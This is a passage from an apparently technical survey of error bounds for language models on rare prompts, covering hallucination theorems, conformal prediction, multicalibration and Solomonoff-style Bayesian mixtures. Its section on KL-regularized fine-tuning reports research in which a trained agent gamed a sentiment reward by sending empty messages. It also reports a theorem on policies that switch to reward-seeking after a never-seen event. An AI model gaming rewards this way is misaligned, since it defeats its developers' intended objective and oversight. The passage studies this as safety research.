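In a chain of order m, the next state depends on the last m states. Han and colleagues show that for fixed m of at least 2, the prediction risk is of order (kᵐ⁺¹/n) · ln(n/kᵐ⁺¹), provided n is larger than some multiple of kᵐ⁺¹. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and contexts of two tokens, kᵐ⁺¹ is 1.25 × 10¹⁴, about 370 times the number of tokens in the Pile. Language models predict well from far longer contexts, so they must be using regularities that an arbitrary chain lacks.

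Balasundaram, Narashiman and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings*, quantify one such regularity. From n observations after a context with d possible next words, the best guaranteed error is about (d−1)/(2n) for large n. If the learner also knows the next-word distribution after a similar context, and knows that the true distribution is within Δ nats of it, a suitable mixture of the two estimates has an error of at most the smaller of (d−1)/(2n) and Δ. If the rare state in the earlier example had a known neighbor within 0.01 nats, its error would fall from 0.045 to at most 0.01 nats. The limit Δ holds even with no observations after the context.

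But the learner has to know which contexts are similar. Balasundaram and colleagues judge similarity by embeddings, the lists of numbers with which models represent words and contexts. They prove that nearby embeddings imply similar next-word distributions if the true process varies smoothly with the embedding. In their experiments with models that predict each word from the previous one, borrowing from neighbors consistently lowered test perplexity, but this is again an average. If a rare prompt has an embedding close to a common one's but a different true continuation, the smoothness assumption fails there, and borrowing makes the prediction worse.

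### Estimating what a sample has missed

Real text has no short, fixed list of states, and how much a sample misses isn't known in advance. The *missing mass* is the total probability of all items absent from the sample. The Good–Turing method estimates it by dividing the number of items that occur exactly once in the sample by the sample size.

*Concentration Bounds for Unigram Language Models* (Drukh and Mansour, 2005) illustrates the estimate with the names in a graduate seminar: Alice, Bob, Charlie, Dan, Eve, Frank, two Georges and two Henries. Six of the ten students have a name that occurs once, so the estimated missing mass is 0.6. The next student drawn from the university has roughly a 60% chance of having a name not on the list.

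This works because a student's name is missing from the other nine students' names exactly when it occurs once on the full list. The share of students whose names occur once is therefore the share whose names would be new to someone who had seen the other nine. For n independent draws from any distribution, the error of the estimate is of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. The estimate gives the total probability of the unseen items, but not what they are or how the probability is divided among them.

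### Facts seen once and false statements

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses the missing mass to derive a lower bound on how often a model makes false statements. The bound concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule determines, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives another example, the publication date of *The Shining*, which a model can learn only by repetition. The bound doesn't apply to arithmetic, because arithmetic follows rules.

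Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with probability z have an average probability of z in true text. Suppose 20% of the facts in future text are absent from the training data. A calibrated model can't give every unseen statement probability zero, because their true probabilities average more than zero, so it has to put roughly 20% of its probability on unseen statements. Far more of these are false than true, and nothing in the training data distinguishes them, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

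In the simplest version of the theorem, with probability at least 99%,

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 · (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. The theorem assumes that the documents are independent draws from an unchanging source, that each contains at most one fact, and that all of them are true. It also assumes regularity: given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability. The model generates text without a prompt. Clean data and a static world make the learner's task easier, so Kalai and Vempala expect real conditions to produce more errors.

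*Why Language Models Hallucinate* adds prompts and the answer "I don't know". In its model of arbitrary facts, each prompt has one correct answer, drawn at random from a list and independent of the answers to other prompts. A training example pairs a prompt with either the correct answer or "I don't know". The singleton rate is the number of prompts that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by the number N of training examples. With probability at least 99%, any learning method has

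error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(fewest wrong answers to any prompt) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* also describes a calibrated method whose error rate is at most about the singleton rate. For birthdays, each person has 364 wrong dates. With 100 million training examples and a singleton rate of 20%, a perfectly calibrated model errs in at least 18.0% of its responses, and this method errs in at most 20.1%.

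Local error measures the error after a single prompt. If a person's birthday is absent from the training data, all 365 dates are equally likely to the learner. If true text always gives the correct date, a uniform guess has a local error of ln 365, or about 5.9 nats. This is the same ln k error as at an unvisited state of a Markov chain, with k = 365. No method can do better on average over the possible birthdays, so an ideal learner can still have a large error after a rare prompt.

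### Objections to the seen-once bounds

Kalai and Vempala's theorem is consistent with a model that never makes false statements, although their paper's title suggests otherwise. A program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, and otherwise answers "I don't know", makes no errors but predicts text poorly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* therefore limits the conclusion to base models, which have only been through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining favors calibration because a miscalibrated model could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. Later training can sacrifice some calibration to reduce errors. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tests this tradeoff directly. Deliberately concentrating a model's probability on well-learned facts made the model less calibrated and reduced its false statements.

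Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, keep the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and show that even without calibration, nearly all the probability that a model puts on unseen statements goes to false ones. If there are at most 1,000 facts and a million unseen statements, then with probability at least 95%, a model that produces unseen statements 10% of the time produces false ones at least 9.8% of the time. More training data doesn't help unless the model produces fewer unseen statements. Giving up calibration isn't enough if the model keeps making new statements without feedback on which are true.

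Models still guess after later training, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes this partly to grading. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines give no credit for "I don't know", so any guess with a chance of being right raises the expected score. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, and answering raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 90% likely to be right.

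Kalai and Vempala argue that many facts can appear only once even in a corpus the size of the web, because developers remove duplicates and because, in many natural distributions, a constant share of items occurs once however large the sample grows. They accept that most academic papers are mentioned in several places, so the theorem doesn't explain why models invent citations. Limited model capacity could be the reason.

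Regularity is the most questionable assumption, because many unseen facts are partly predictable. For example, someone who eats the same lunch every day will probably eat it tomorrow. Kalai and Vempala allow some statements to be up to r times as likely as the average unseen one, but this multiplies an error term by r, and for predictable facts the bound can then guarantee nothing. Das and Srivastava also note that the framework has no independent notion of truth. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true sentence that Wikipedia would never contain counts as a hallucination.

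They ran a small test in which this last assumption fails. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked people and four language models whether each generated text could be a review. The share of generated texts judged not to be reviews closely followed the share that were absent from the training data. Whether this holds for large language models is unknown.

### Why no method can cover every prompt

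When the data don't determine the right answer, a method can still output a set of candidates that is likely to contain it. Conformal prediction does this without assuming anything about the form of the distribution, as long as the calibration examples and the new example come from the same distribution. The split version scores how badly each correct answer in a held-out set fits its prompt, then finds a threshold that about 90% of these scores fall at or below. For a new prompt, it outputs every candidate whose score is at or below the threshold. The set contains the correct answer at least 90% of the time, on average over prompts and calibration data.

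A method that always succeeds on 90% of prompts and always fails on the other 10% satisfies this guarantee. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) gives the example of subgroups of patients who receive inaccurate predictions. The pointwise version, *conditional coverage*, requires 90% coverage for every value of the input. The paper presents an impossibility theorem that it credits to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman. If a method for predicting numbers has conditional coverage under every distribution, its intervals have infinite expected length whenever the inputs follow a non-discrete distribution. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) reviews later results that show similar obstacles for weaker goals and for estimating a conditional mean or median.

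The theorem doesn't strictly apply to prompts, because they are discrete, but a similar argument does. Let a prompt c have probability p, and let the method use n calibration examples. Pick any candidate answer y and change the true distribution so that y is always correct after c. This change can affect the calibration data only if they contain c, which happens with probability at most np. Under the changed distribution, the method must include y with probability at least 0.9. Under the original distribution, it must therefore include y with probability at least 0.9 − np. The same is true of every other candidate.

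With p = 10⁻⁶ and n = 10,000, the output must contain on average at least 89% of all possible answers. A method can therefore meet a pointwise guarantee for rare prompts only by ruling out few answers. A useful guarantee needs either an assumption about how prompts relate to each other, such as smoothness, or a less demanding goal.

### Guarantees for groups of prompts

A less demanding goal is to give guarantees for groups of prompts large enough to appear in the data, rather than for single prompts. *Multicalibration* requires the confidence assigned to a model's answers to match their actual accuracy within every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap. This also addresses the calibration errors described earlier, which can cancel between groups. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model that is overconfident about academic citations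 and underconfident about US state capitals.

*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) uses a definition that allows larger calibration errors on rarer groups of prompts. For each group g, the squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level, averaged over the group, must be at most τ/μ(g), where τ is a fixed tolerance and μ(g) is the probability of the group. This limit grows with rarity as the bound D/P(c) does. With τ = 0.0001, a group containing 10% of prompts can have an average squared gap of 0.001, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 3 percentage points. For a group containing one prompt in 10,000, the limit is 1, which every predictor satisfies.

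The usual multicalibration algorithm starts from any confidence score and corrects it repeatedly. Each step finds the combination of group and confidence level with the largest product of probability and squared gap between confidence and observed accuracy, then sets the confidence there to the observed accuracy. This lowers the Brier error, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, by that product. If every input were its own group, exact multicalibration would give the true probability for each one. This pointwise guarantee would require data on every input.

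Errors can also cancel within a group. Fedorova and colleagues studied answers by Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to questions about computer security. Among held-out answers with a confidence of 70–80%, mean confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, so the two seem to match. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model had considered several plausible answers in its written reasoning, compared with 90.6% for the other 53 answers, and mean confidence was about 76% in both cases. The overall accuracy implies that the less accurate group had only about 34 answers, but its shortfall of 26 points is about three standard errors.

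They therefore added groups based on features of the reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or revises an earlier claim. On four question-answering benchmarks, this lowered the Brier error by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with topic groups alone. The method changed the confidence scores but not the model's answers. It needs labeled examples that represent the prompts in use, and Fedorova and colleagues warn that a predictor fitted to trivia questions may do badly on political ones.

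Conformal methods have similar extensions. The simplest uses a separate threshold for each group. This takes at least 9 calibration examples per group for 90% coverage and at least 99 for 99% coverage. With fewer, only the set of all candidates guarantees the coverage. If one prompt in 1,000 belongs to a group, collecting 9 examples from it takes 9,000 prompts on average.

Other versions let the threshold vary with the prompt. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) makes it depend on features of the input and reports better reliability in subgroups. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) learns a correction from the prompt's embedding. Its coverage is still guaranteed only on average over prompts, but measured coverage improves across different kinds of prompts.

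*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) notes that methods with guarantees for many groups tend to output larger sets or keep fewer of a model's claims. This is a milder form of the problem in the impossibility theorem, where the output had to include almost everything.

### How many samples it takes to meet a rare prefix

A held-out test can reveal an error after a particular prefix only if the test contains that prefix. If a prefix has probability p, then n independent texts all lack it with probability (1−p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ⁿᵖ. A tester therefore needs about 3/p texts for a 95% chance of seeing the prefix at least once, and about 4.6/p for a 99% chance.

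One occurrence of c supplies only one true next token, which may expose a large error but isn't enough to measure d(c). Suppose the tester knows the entropy after c, and the loss on a single token has a standard deviation of 1 nat. Measuring the mean loss with a standard error of 0.1 nats then takes 100 occurrences.

| Prefix probability | Texts needed to meet it once, with 95% probability | Texts needed to meet it 100 times, on average |
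|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 100 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 100 billion |

A typical 100-token prefix, with a probability of around 10⁻¹¹¹, is out of reach of any test set.

By the same calculation, if a model makes no detectable error on n texts, then with 95% confidence the total probability of texts on which it would make one is below 3/n. Those texts can still include any number of individually rare prompts, and the test gives no information about which ones. Learning more requires extrapolating from failures that do occur, as in the forecasts of rare behaviors covered with the measurements on large models.

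The figure 3/n also holds for a single prefix that the tester named before drawing the sample. A bound that covers all missing prefixes at once is weaker. Drukh and Mansour prove that, with probability at least 1 − η, every item absent from n independent draws has a probability below ln(n/η)/n. For a million draws and η = 0.05, this bound is about 0.000017, or one in 60,000.

A tester can give the model the rare prefix c directly, as often as needed, instead of waiting for it to appear. This takes very little effort and reveals Q's distribution after c, but not P's. The tester still needs someone who knows the right continuation, a rule that determines it, or a process whose probabilities are known by design.

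## Bayesian prediction: error bounds that hold after an observed prefix

If we know only that a predictor's average error is D, its error after a rare prefix c could be as large as D/P(c), where P(c) is the probability of the prefix. For a Bayesian predictor, the bound grows only with the logarithm of 1/P(c) and covers all predictions after the prefix. This bound requires the predictor to assign the true process positive prior probability. Even then, a misleading prefix can cause a large error.

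### The mixture and its total error

A Bayesian predictor starts with a finite or countable list of candidate processes P₁, P₂, and so on. Each has a positive prior weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. The predictor uses their weighted average, the *mixture*:

ξ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ · Pᵢ(x)

Here ξ takes the place of the model Q. The next-token distribution of ξ after c is an average of the candidates' next-token distributions, weighted by their posteriors. A candidate's posterior weight is its prior weight times the probability it gave to c, rescaled so that the weights again sum to 1. Candidates that predicted c well therefore gain influence.

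Suppose the list includes the true process P, with weight w. No term in the sum is negative, so

ξ(x) ≥ w · P(x) for every text x.

This property is *dominance*. It means that ln(P(x)/ξ(x)) is at most ln(1/w) for every text. The expected value of that logarithm is the total divergence, so

D ≤ ln(1/w).

In *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*, Hutter proves this for any such list of candidates. The bound doesn't depend on the length of the text. With 1,000 equally weighted candidates, D is at most 6.9 nats.

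Dominance also limits the loss on each individual text. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, states as an optimality theorem that the mixture's total log loss on any sequence exceeds that of candidate i by at most ln(1/wᵢ), even if the true process isn't on the list. In that case, D is at most ln(1/wᵢ) plus the divergence between P and candidate i, which usually grows with the length of the text.

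### The bound after a prefix

Let y be a continuation of the prefix c. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(y|c) / ξ(y|c) = ( P(cy) / ξ(cy) ) · ( ξ(c) / P(c) ).

Dominance limits the first factor on the right to 1/w, so

ln( P(y|c) / ξ(y|c) ) ≤ ln(1/w) + ln( ξ(c) / P(c) ).

Averaging over true continuations gives the same bound for D_c, the divergence over the whole continuation. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, write this bound as the negative logarithm of the posterior weight of the true process after c.

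The term ln(ξ(c)/P(c)) is how much lower the mixture's loss on c is than the true process's. The mixture's total loss can exceed the true process's by at most ln(1/w), so a lower loss on c allows that much more excess loss later. A prefix's rarity does not by itself increase the term. A typical 100-token prefix has a probability of around 10⁻¹¹¹, but the term is close to zero if the mixture gives the prefix about the same probability.

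We usually can't compute this term because P is unknown, but we can bound it with high probability. For a small δ, we mark the first prefix c of each text at which ξ(c)/P(c) reaches 1/δ, if there is one. No marked prefix begins with another, so their total probability is at most 1 under ξ and therefore at most δ under P. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the term stays below ln(1/δ) at every position.

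This argument does not limit the extra term when someone chooses the prefix. But ξ(c) is at most 1, so the extra term is at most ln(1/P(c)). The table shows the bounds for w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

| Prefix | Bound on D_c for the mixture | Reciprocal bound D/P(c), with D = ln(1/w) |
|---|---|---|
| Empty prefix | 69.3 nats | 69.3 nats |
| Every prefix of a true text, with 99% probability | 73.9 nats | no fixed value |
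| Any prefix with P(c) = 10⁻⁶ | 83.1 nats | 69 million nats |
| Any prefix with P(c) = 10⁻¹¹¹ | 325 nats | 7 × 10¹¹² nats |

For the next token alone, smoothing's per-token cap of 15.4 nats is tighter than the 83-nat bound, but the 83-nat bound limits the total error over all future tokens. After a one-in-a-million prefix, the expected number of later positions with a local error of 1 nat or more is therefore at most 83, however long the text continues. Over 1,000 tokens, the mean error is at most 0.083 nats.

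If prompts come from a distribution R instead of P, the mean of D_c over prompts of a given length is at most ln(1/w) + KL(R‖P), in line with the Donsker–Varadhan inequality.

### Missing data and misleading prefixes

A mixture can be wrong after a rare prefix because it has no relevant data. Suppose a mixture gives equal weight to the true process and the model from the earlier two-context example, which reverses the true probabilities (0.99, 0.01) after context B. The two agree everywhere else, so text without B leaves their weights equal. At the first B, the mixture predicts (0.5, 0.5), and its error is about 0.64 nats. The bound is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, because both candidates give B the same probability. Dominance therefore rules out the reversed model's error of 4.5 nats, but not the smaller error that comes from having no data on what follows B.

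A misleading prefix is worse. Suppose a mixture gives equal weight to two coins, one that lands heads with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.1, and the 0.9 coin is the true one. The expected total error over all future tosses is at most ln 2.

Now suppose the first three tosses are tails. The true coin gives this prefix a probability of 0.001, and the other coin gives it 0.729. The posterior weight of the true coin falls from 0.5 to 0.001/0.730, or about 0.0014, so the mixture gives heads a probability of only about 0.101. The local error is

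0.9 · ln(0.9/0.101) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.899) ≈ 1.75 nats.

This single error is 2.5 times the bound on the expected total. But three tails have a probability of only 0.001, so the error adds 0.00175 nats to D.

After three tails, the conditional bound limits the total expected error on all future tosses to ln 730, or 6.59 nats. The expected error adds up to exactly this amount as the tosses continue and the posterior weight of the true coin returns to 1. Each new toss raises the log-odds in favor of the true coin by 1.76 on average, so the weights are even again after roughly four more tosses. The reciprocal bound for the same prefix would be 693 nats.

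Adding a candidate can reduce the error after a misleading prefix. For example, a third candidate could follow the 0.1 coin for three tosses and the 0.9 coin from then on, with prior weight 0.1, leaving 0.45 for each of the original coins. After three tails, the candidates that predict like the true coin have a combined weight of 0.18. The error on the next toss falls to 0.96 nats, and the bound on the whole future falls to 1.70 nats. But the bound on D rises from 0.69 to 0.80 nats because the true process starts with less weight.

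### Solomonoff's predictor

Ray Solomonoff's universal predictor, proposed in the 1960s, contains switching candidates of this kind for every position. Its list covers every process that a computer program can describe. The weight of a process P is about 2 to the power −K(P), where K(P) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of P, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it on a fixed universal computer. D is therefore at most about K(P) · ln 2.

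The weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ used above corresponds to a program of 100 bits. A program for natural language would be far longer. If the shortest one had a million bits, D would be at most 693,000 nats, or about 0.000002 nats per token when averaged over a sequence as long as the 334-billion-token Pile.

No program can compute this predictor exactly. Sterkenburg explains why with an argument that goes back to Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor of binary sequences, we can build a sequence by always choosing a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. This sequence is computable, but the predictor's loss is at least ln 2 nats on every bit. So no computable predictor can learn all computable sequences. Sterkenburg also notes that it is hard to evaluate the assumption that nature generates only computable processes.

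For this predictor, Chernov and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't involve the probability of the prefix. For a prefix c of length n,

D_c ≤ ( K(P|c) + K(n) ) · ln 2 + constant.

K(P|c) is the length of the shortest program that computes P when given c as input. K(n), the complexity of the number n, is at most about 2·log₂ n bits. For a 100-token prefix this is about 13 bits, or 9 nats, compared with 256 nats for ln(1/P(c)). But the constant depends on which universal computer is used, and the theorem does not specify its value.

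The proof uses a general version of the switching candidate. For each n, it constructs a process that follows Solomonoff's predictor for the first n tokens, then switches to a mixture of all candidates that favors those easy to describe given those tokens. Specifying this process takes little more than specifying n, so its weight in Solomonoff's predictor is about 2 to the power −K(n). By dominance, the predictor assigns every sequence at least that weight times the probability the process assigns it, and the error bound follows.

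Chernov and colleagues illustrate the benefit of conditioning on the prefix with a sequence that repeats one random image forever. An image of 512 × 512 pixels with 24 bits of color each has a complexity of about 6.3 million bits. The bound on the total error is therefore over 4 million nats, although any sensible predictor would predict the same image again after a few repetitions. Once the first image is part of the prefix, K(P|c) is close to zero, so only a constant remains in the conditional bound.

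The term K(n) can't be removed entirely. For any computable process that gives every prefix a positive probability, Chernov and colleagues construct a sequence of prefixes after which the next-token error is at least K(n)/3 nats, minus a constant, so the error has no upper limit as n grows. With a fair coin, for example, Solomonoff's predictor becomes almost certain after a long enough run of heads that the next toss will be heads, but the true probability is still 1/2.

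### Randomness deficiency

The run of heads is a problem because it is very unlike typical output from a fair coin. The *randomness deficiency* of a prefix c measures how atypical the prefix is, in bits. It equals log₂(M(c)/P(c)), where M is Solomonoff's predictor and P is the true process. This is the extra term in the conditional bound, apart from the base of the logarithm. If P generates the text, the probability that the deficiency ever reaches 20 bits is at most 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million.

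For an ordinary mixture, the bound includes the whole deficiency. For Solomonoff's predictor, Chernov and colleagues replace the deficiency with its complexity as a number, which is at most about twice the base-2 logarithm of the deficiency. Ignoring constants, a deficiency of 20 bits then adds about 9 bits to the bound instead of 20, and one of 369 bits adds about 17. This version of the bound no longer includes the prefix length.

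The improvement requires a different measure of how much information the prefix gives about the process. Suppose a process outputs n zeros and then only ones. After the n zeros, the prefix has probability 1 and is typical, but Solomonoff's predictor still assigns a high probability to another zero. Its error is about K(n) · ln 2 nats. The ordinary K(P|c) is close to zero here, because a program can count the zeros in c to find when the ones begin. A bound based on K(P|c) and the deficiency alone would therefore be false. Chernov and colleagues use a version of complexity that requires a program to give the same output for every extension of c, so it can't use the point where c ends.

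### Convergence with probability 1 and on each random sequence

The expected total error is finite, so the mixture's next-token probabilities converge to the true ones with probability 1, as Hutter proves.

Hutter and Muchnik (2007) show in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* that there are rarely many large errors. They measure the error at each position by the squared Hellinger distance between the next-token distributions. The expected number of positions where this error is at least 0.1 is at most ln(1/w)/0.1, or 693 for w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The probability of 893 or more such positions is at most e⁻¹⁰, about 0.00005. These bounds cover an infinite sequence but don't restrict where in it the errors occur.

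Convergence with probability 1 allows exceptions whose total probability is zero. Ideally, every exception would be recognizably strange, like an endless run of heads from a fair coin. Martin-Löf randomness makes this notion of strangeness precise. A sequence is random for P if its deficiency stays below some finite limit at every length. Such a sequence passes every effective statistical test, including the law of large numbers, and the set of random sequences has probability 1.

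For at least some versions of Solomonoff's predictor (versions differ, for example, in the choice of universal computer), Hutter and Muchnik construct a random sequence on which the predictions never converge to the true probabilities. This is possible because a limit on the deficiency restricts only the accumulated ratio of M to P, so the predictions can keep moving above and below the true values while the gains and losses in that ratio cancel. Hutter and Muchnik also show that a mixture of only the computable probability distributions does converge on every random sequence.

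### When only some positions matter

In a conversation, we usually care how accurately a model predicts the answers, not the questions. A simple rule may determine the answers even if no simple process generates the questions. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, give the example of classifying films as black-and-white or color. The classifier is simple, but a realistic distribution over films is very complex, and the usual bound K(P) · ln 2 includes the complexity of both.

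The simplest case Bauwens and Kuznetsov study is a binary sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before it and the other bits are arbitrary. The error at a repeated bit is the probability that the predictor gives to the wrong value. Earlier work had shown that these errors converge to zero, but not how fast. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that the sum of the errors can be infinite, although it grows slowly, and that the sum of their squares, or of any power above 1, is always finite. The errors 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have both properties.

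If the sum of squared errors is finite, only finitely many errors can exceed 0.1, or any other positive threshold. For general patterns, however, the proven bound on this sum grows exponentially with the length k of the program that describes the pattern. If a k-bit program computes each label from its input within a fixed time limit, the bound is much smaller, of order k³ · (log k)⁴. This smaller bound holds for every sequence of inputs, including one that an adversary chooses.

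The infinite sums arise because the predictor also predicts the inputs, and an unusual series of inputs can mislead it about the labels. A variant that treats the inputs as given keeps the sum of errors finite. For the repeated bits, the sequences that produce an infinite sum are not computable.

### Staying close to a Bayesian imitator

The candidates that let a mixture recover after a misleading prefix also create a problem when a program searches for high-reward behavior. Developers often fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. The reward is usually an imperfect measure of what they want, so they also limit the KL divergence between the new policy and the original model. A policy is a distribution over actions, here tokens, given the history so far.

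In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) examine whether this limit on KL(π‖ξ) also keeps the new policy π close to the people P whom the original model ξ imitates. It may not, because dominance limits KL(P‖ξ), which averages over people's actions, while KL(π‖ξ) averages over the new policy's actions. Suppose people never take a certain action, and the imitator gives it a probability of 0.01 but otherwise matches them. KL(P‖ξ) is then about 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has KL(π‖ξ) = 0, but its KL(π‖P) is infinite.

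Their main theorem concerns a Solomonoff-style imitator in a new situation. Let E be an event that has never happened before, such as the first time that an action would send an email to the White House. When E occurs, there is a policy with nearly the highest achievable expected reward whose divergence from the imitator, over its whole remaining lifetime, is at most a fixed multiple of

K(reward function) + K(E) + K(a number that sets the target reward) + constant.

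The proof modifies each candidate model of the humans by adding an instruction to switch to a reward-seeking policy once E has happened. The modified candidate is only slightly longer, so it starts with only slightly less weight. Its predictions before E are identical to the original's, so data from that period cannot lower its weight relative to the original. The mixture therefore still gives substantial probability to the reward-seeking behavior, and a policy can adopt this behavior with only a small, one-time increase in KL divergence.

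More training data helps very little. The bound depends on the amount of data only because events that have never happened become harder to describe as the data grows. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Limiting total variation instead of KL divergence would be worse, because even with a perfect imitation of the humans, the only actions that would become more likely are those that maximize the reward.

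### The experiment with a language model

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The trained agent plays a teacher in a written conversation, and the original Mixtral plays the student. The reward is a separate sentiment model's score for how positive the student's replies are. Each conversation has 256 tokens, and the agent has a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

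If the original model gives a behavior probability p, a policy that always produces that behavior has a divergence of at least ln(1/p) from the model. A budget of 10 nats therefore allows behavior with an original probability of about 1 in 22,000, and 20 nats allows about 1 in 485 million.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student then replied with empty messages too, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5 each time. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty messages. After that, the original model assigned high probability to further silence, so staying silent used very little more of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent moved toward the same behavior with moderate success. GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and rated the original model's teaching better in 88.7% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and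 84.7% with the 10-nat agent.

When conversations were longer but the total budget stayed the same, empty messages were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Divergence per token is therefore a poor measure of safety, and Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider the total divergence.

They also argue that the agent is further from real teachers than from the model. They judge it implausible that even one in 22,000 training conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student, but they cannot measure the rate because the true distribution is unknown.

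The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that a policy can push a language model into a simple, unusual pattern with little penalty, though the result was bad teaching rather than a catastrophe. It doesn't confirm that the highest-reward policies are simple in general, and Cohen and colleagues say that both the model and the training are too weak to test the full theorem. The evidence comes from seven training runs, one of which they discarded because the agent had learned too little.

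### An imitator that asks when unsure

A mixture gives some probability to any action that even one plausible candidate would take. An earlier proposal reverses this. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that takes an action by itself only as often as every plausible candidate would. It works in three steps:

1. Rank the candidate models of the demonstrator by posterior weight. Keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it.
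2. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining candidates gives it.
3. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, ask the demonstrator to choose the action.

In the coin example, suppose heads and tails are actions and the demonstrator chooses heads with probability 0.9. After three tails, the correct candidate has a posterior weight of 0.0014. With α = 0.001, both candidates remain. The lowest probability that either candidate gives each action is 0.1, so the imitator takes each action 10% of the time and asks for help the other 80%. The mixture would choose tails with 90% probability. With α = 0.01, the imitator would discard the correct candidate and make the same mistake as the mixture.

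Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the correct candidate remains at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w. In this example, α = 0.001 makes that probability at least 99.8%. As long as the correct candidate remains, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would, so any policy's divergence from the demonstrator is at most its divergence from the imitator. They therefore propose using the imitator in place of an ordinary model as the base for fine-tuning.

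This guarantee also covers unusual situations, because the imitator updates its weights only on actions that the demonstrator chose, and the theorem makes no assumption about how the observations arise. Even if an adversary chose the observations, the theorem would still limit how often the imitator discards the correct candidate. However, a prompt with forged demonstrator actions would violate the assumption that the demonstrator chose the actions used in the updates.

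The drawback is that the imitator needs to ask for help. The sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking is finite, so requests become rarer over time, but the proven limit on that sum is of order 1/(α³w), which can be enormous. In a toy example, an imitator with about half a million candidates learned to recommend restaurants to three clients over 32,768 time steps. With equal prior weights, the limit would be about 10⁵⁰, but across 20 runs the imitator asked about 487 times on average, around 4% of the roughly 12,300 recommendations, and no client left.

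The theorems still assume that the correct model of the demonstrator is among the candidates, which is unrealistic when the demonstrator is a person. Cohen and colleagues also know of no practical way to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the candidates, but the researchers hesitate to recommend this where failure could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities.

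### Why the bounds don't transfer to trained networks

No one has shown that a trained network satisfies dominance with a useful weight, but researchers do compare trained networks with Bayesian predictors. Bauwens and Kuznetsov relate Solomonoff's predictor to pretraining, because pretraining searches for parameters that give the training text a high probability. Sterkenburg notes that recent work often invokes Solomonoff induction to help explain deep learning. Cohen and colleagues point out that Mixtral isn't explicitly Bayesian, although its training minimizes the divergence in the direction a Bayesian would choose.

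The derivation uses only the inequality Q(x) ≥ w · P(x), so the bounds hold for any network whose loss on every text exceeds the true process's loss by at most ln(1/w), even if the network doesn't compute a mixture. A low average loss doesn't imply this condition. In the earlier example, where D = 0.1 and the error after one prefix is 100,000 nats, the inequality holds only for w below about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

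Smoothing guarantees dominance, but with a weight w too small to be useful. With the earlier cap of 15.4 nats per token, ln(1/w) is 15,400 nats for texts of 1,000 tokens. Testing on sampled text could refute a stronger inequality but not prove it.

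## Constructed models: nearly equal loss, different behaviour on rare prompts

The earlier bounds allow two models with almost the same held-out loss to respond very differently to a rare prompt. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, construct such pairs, some mathematically and some by training. They conclude that a low loss cannot by itself explain why language models respond sensibly to unusual prompts.

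### Prompts that the true process never produces

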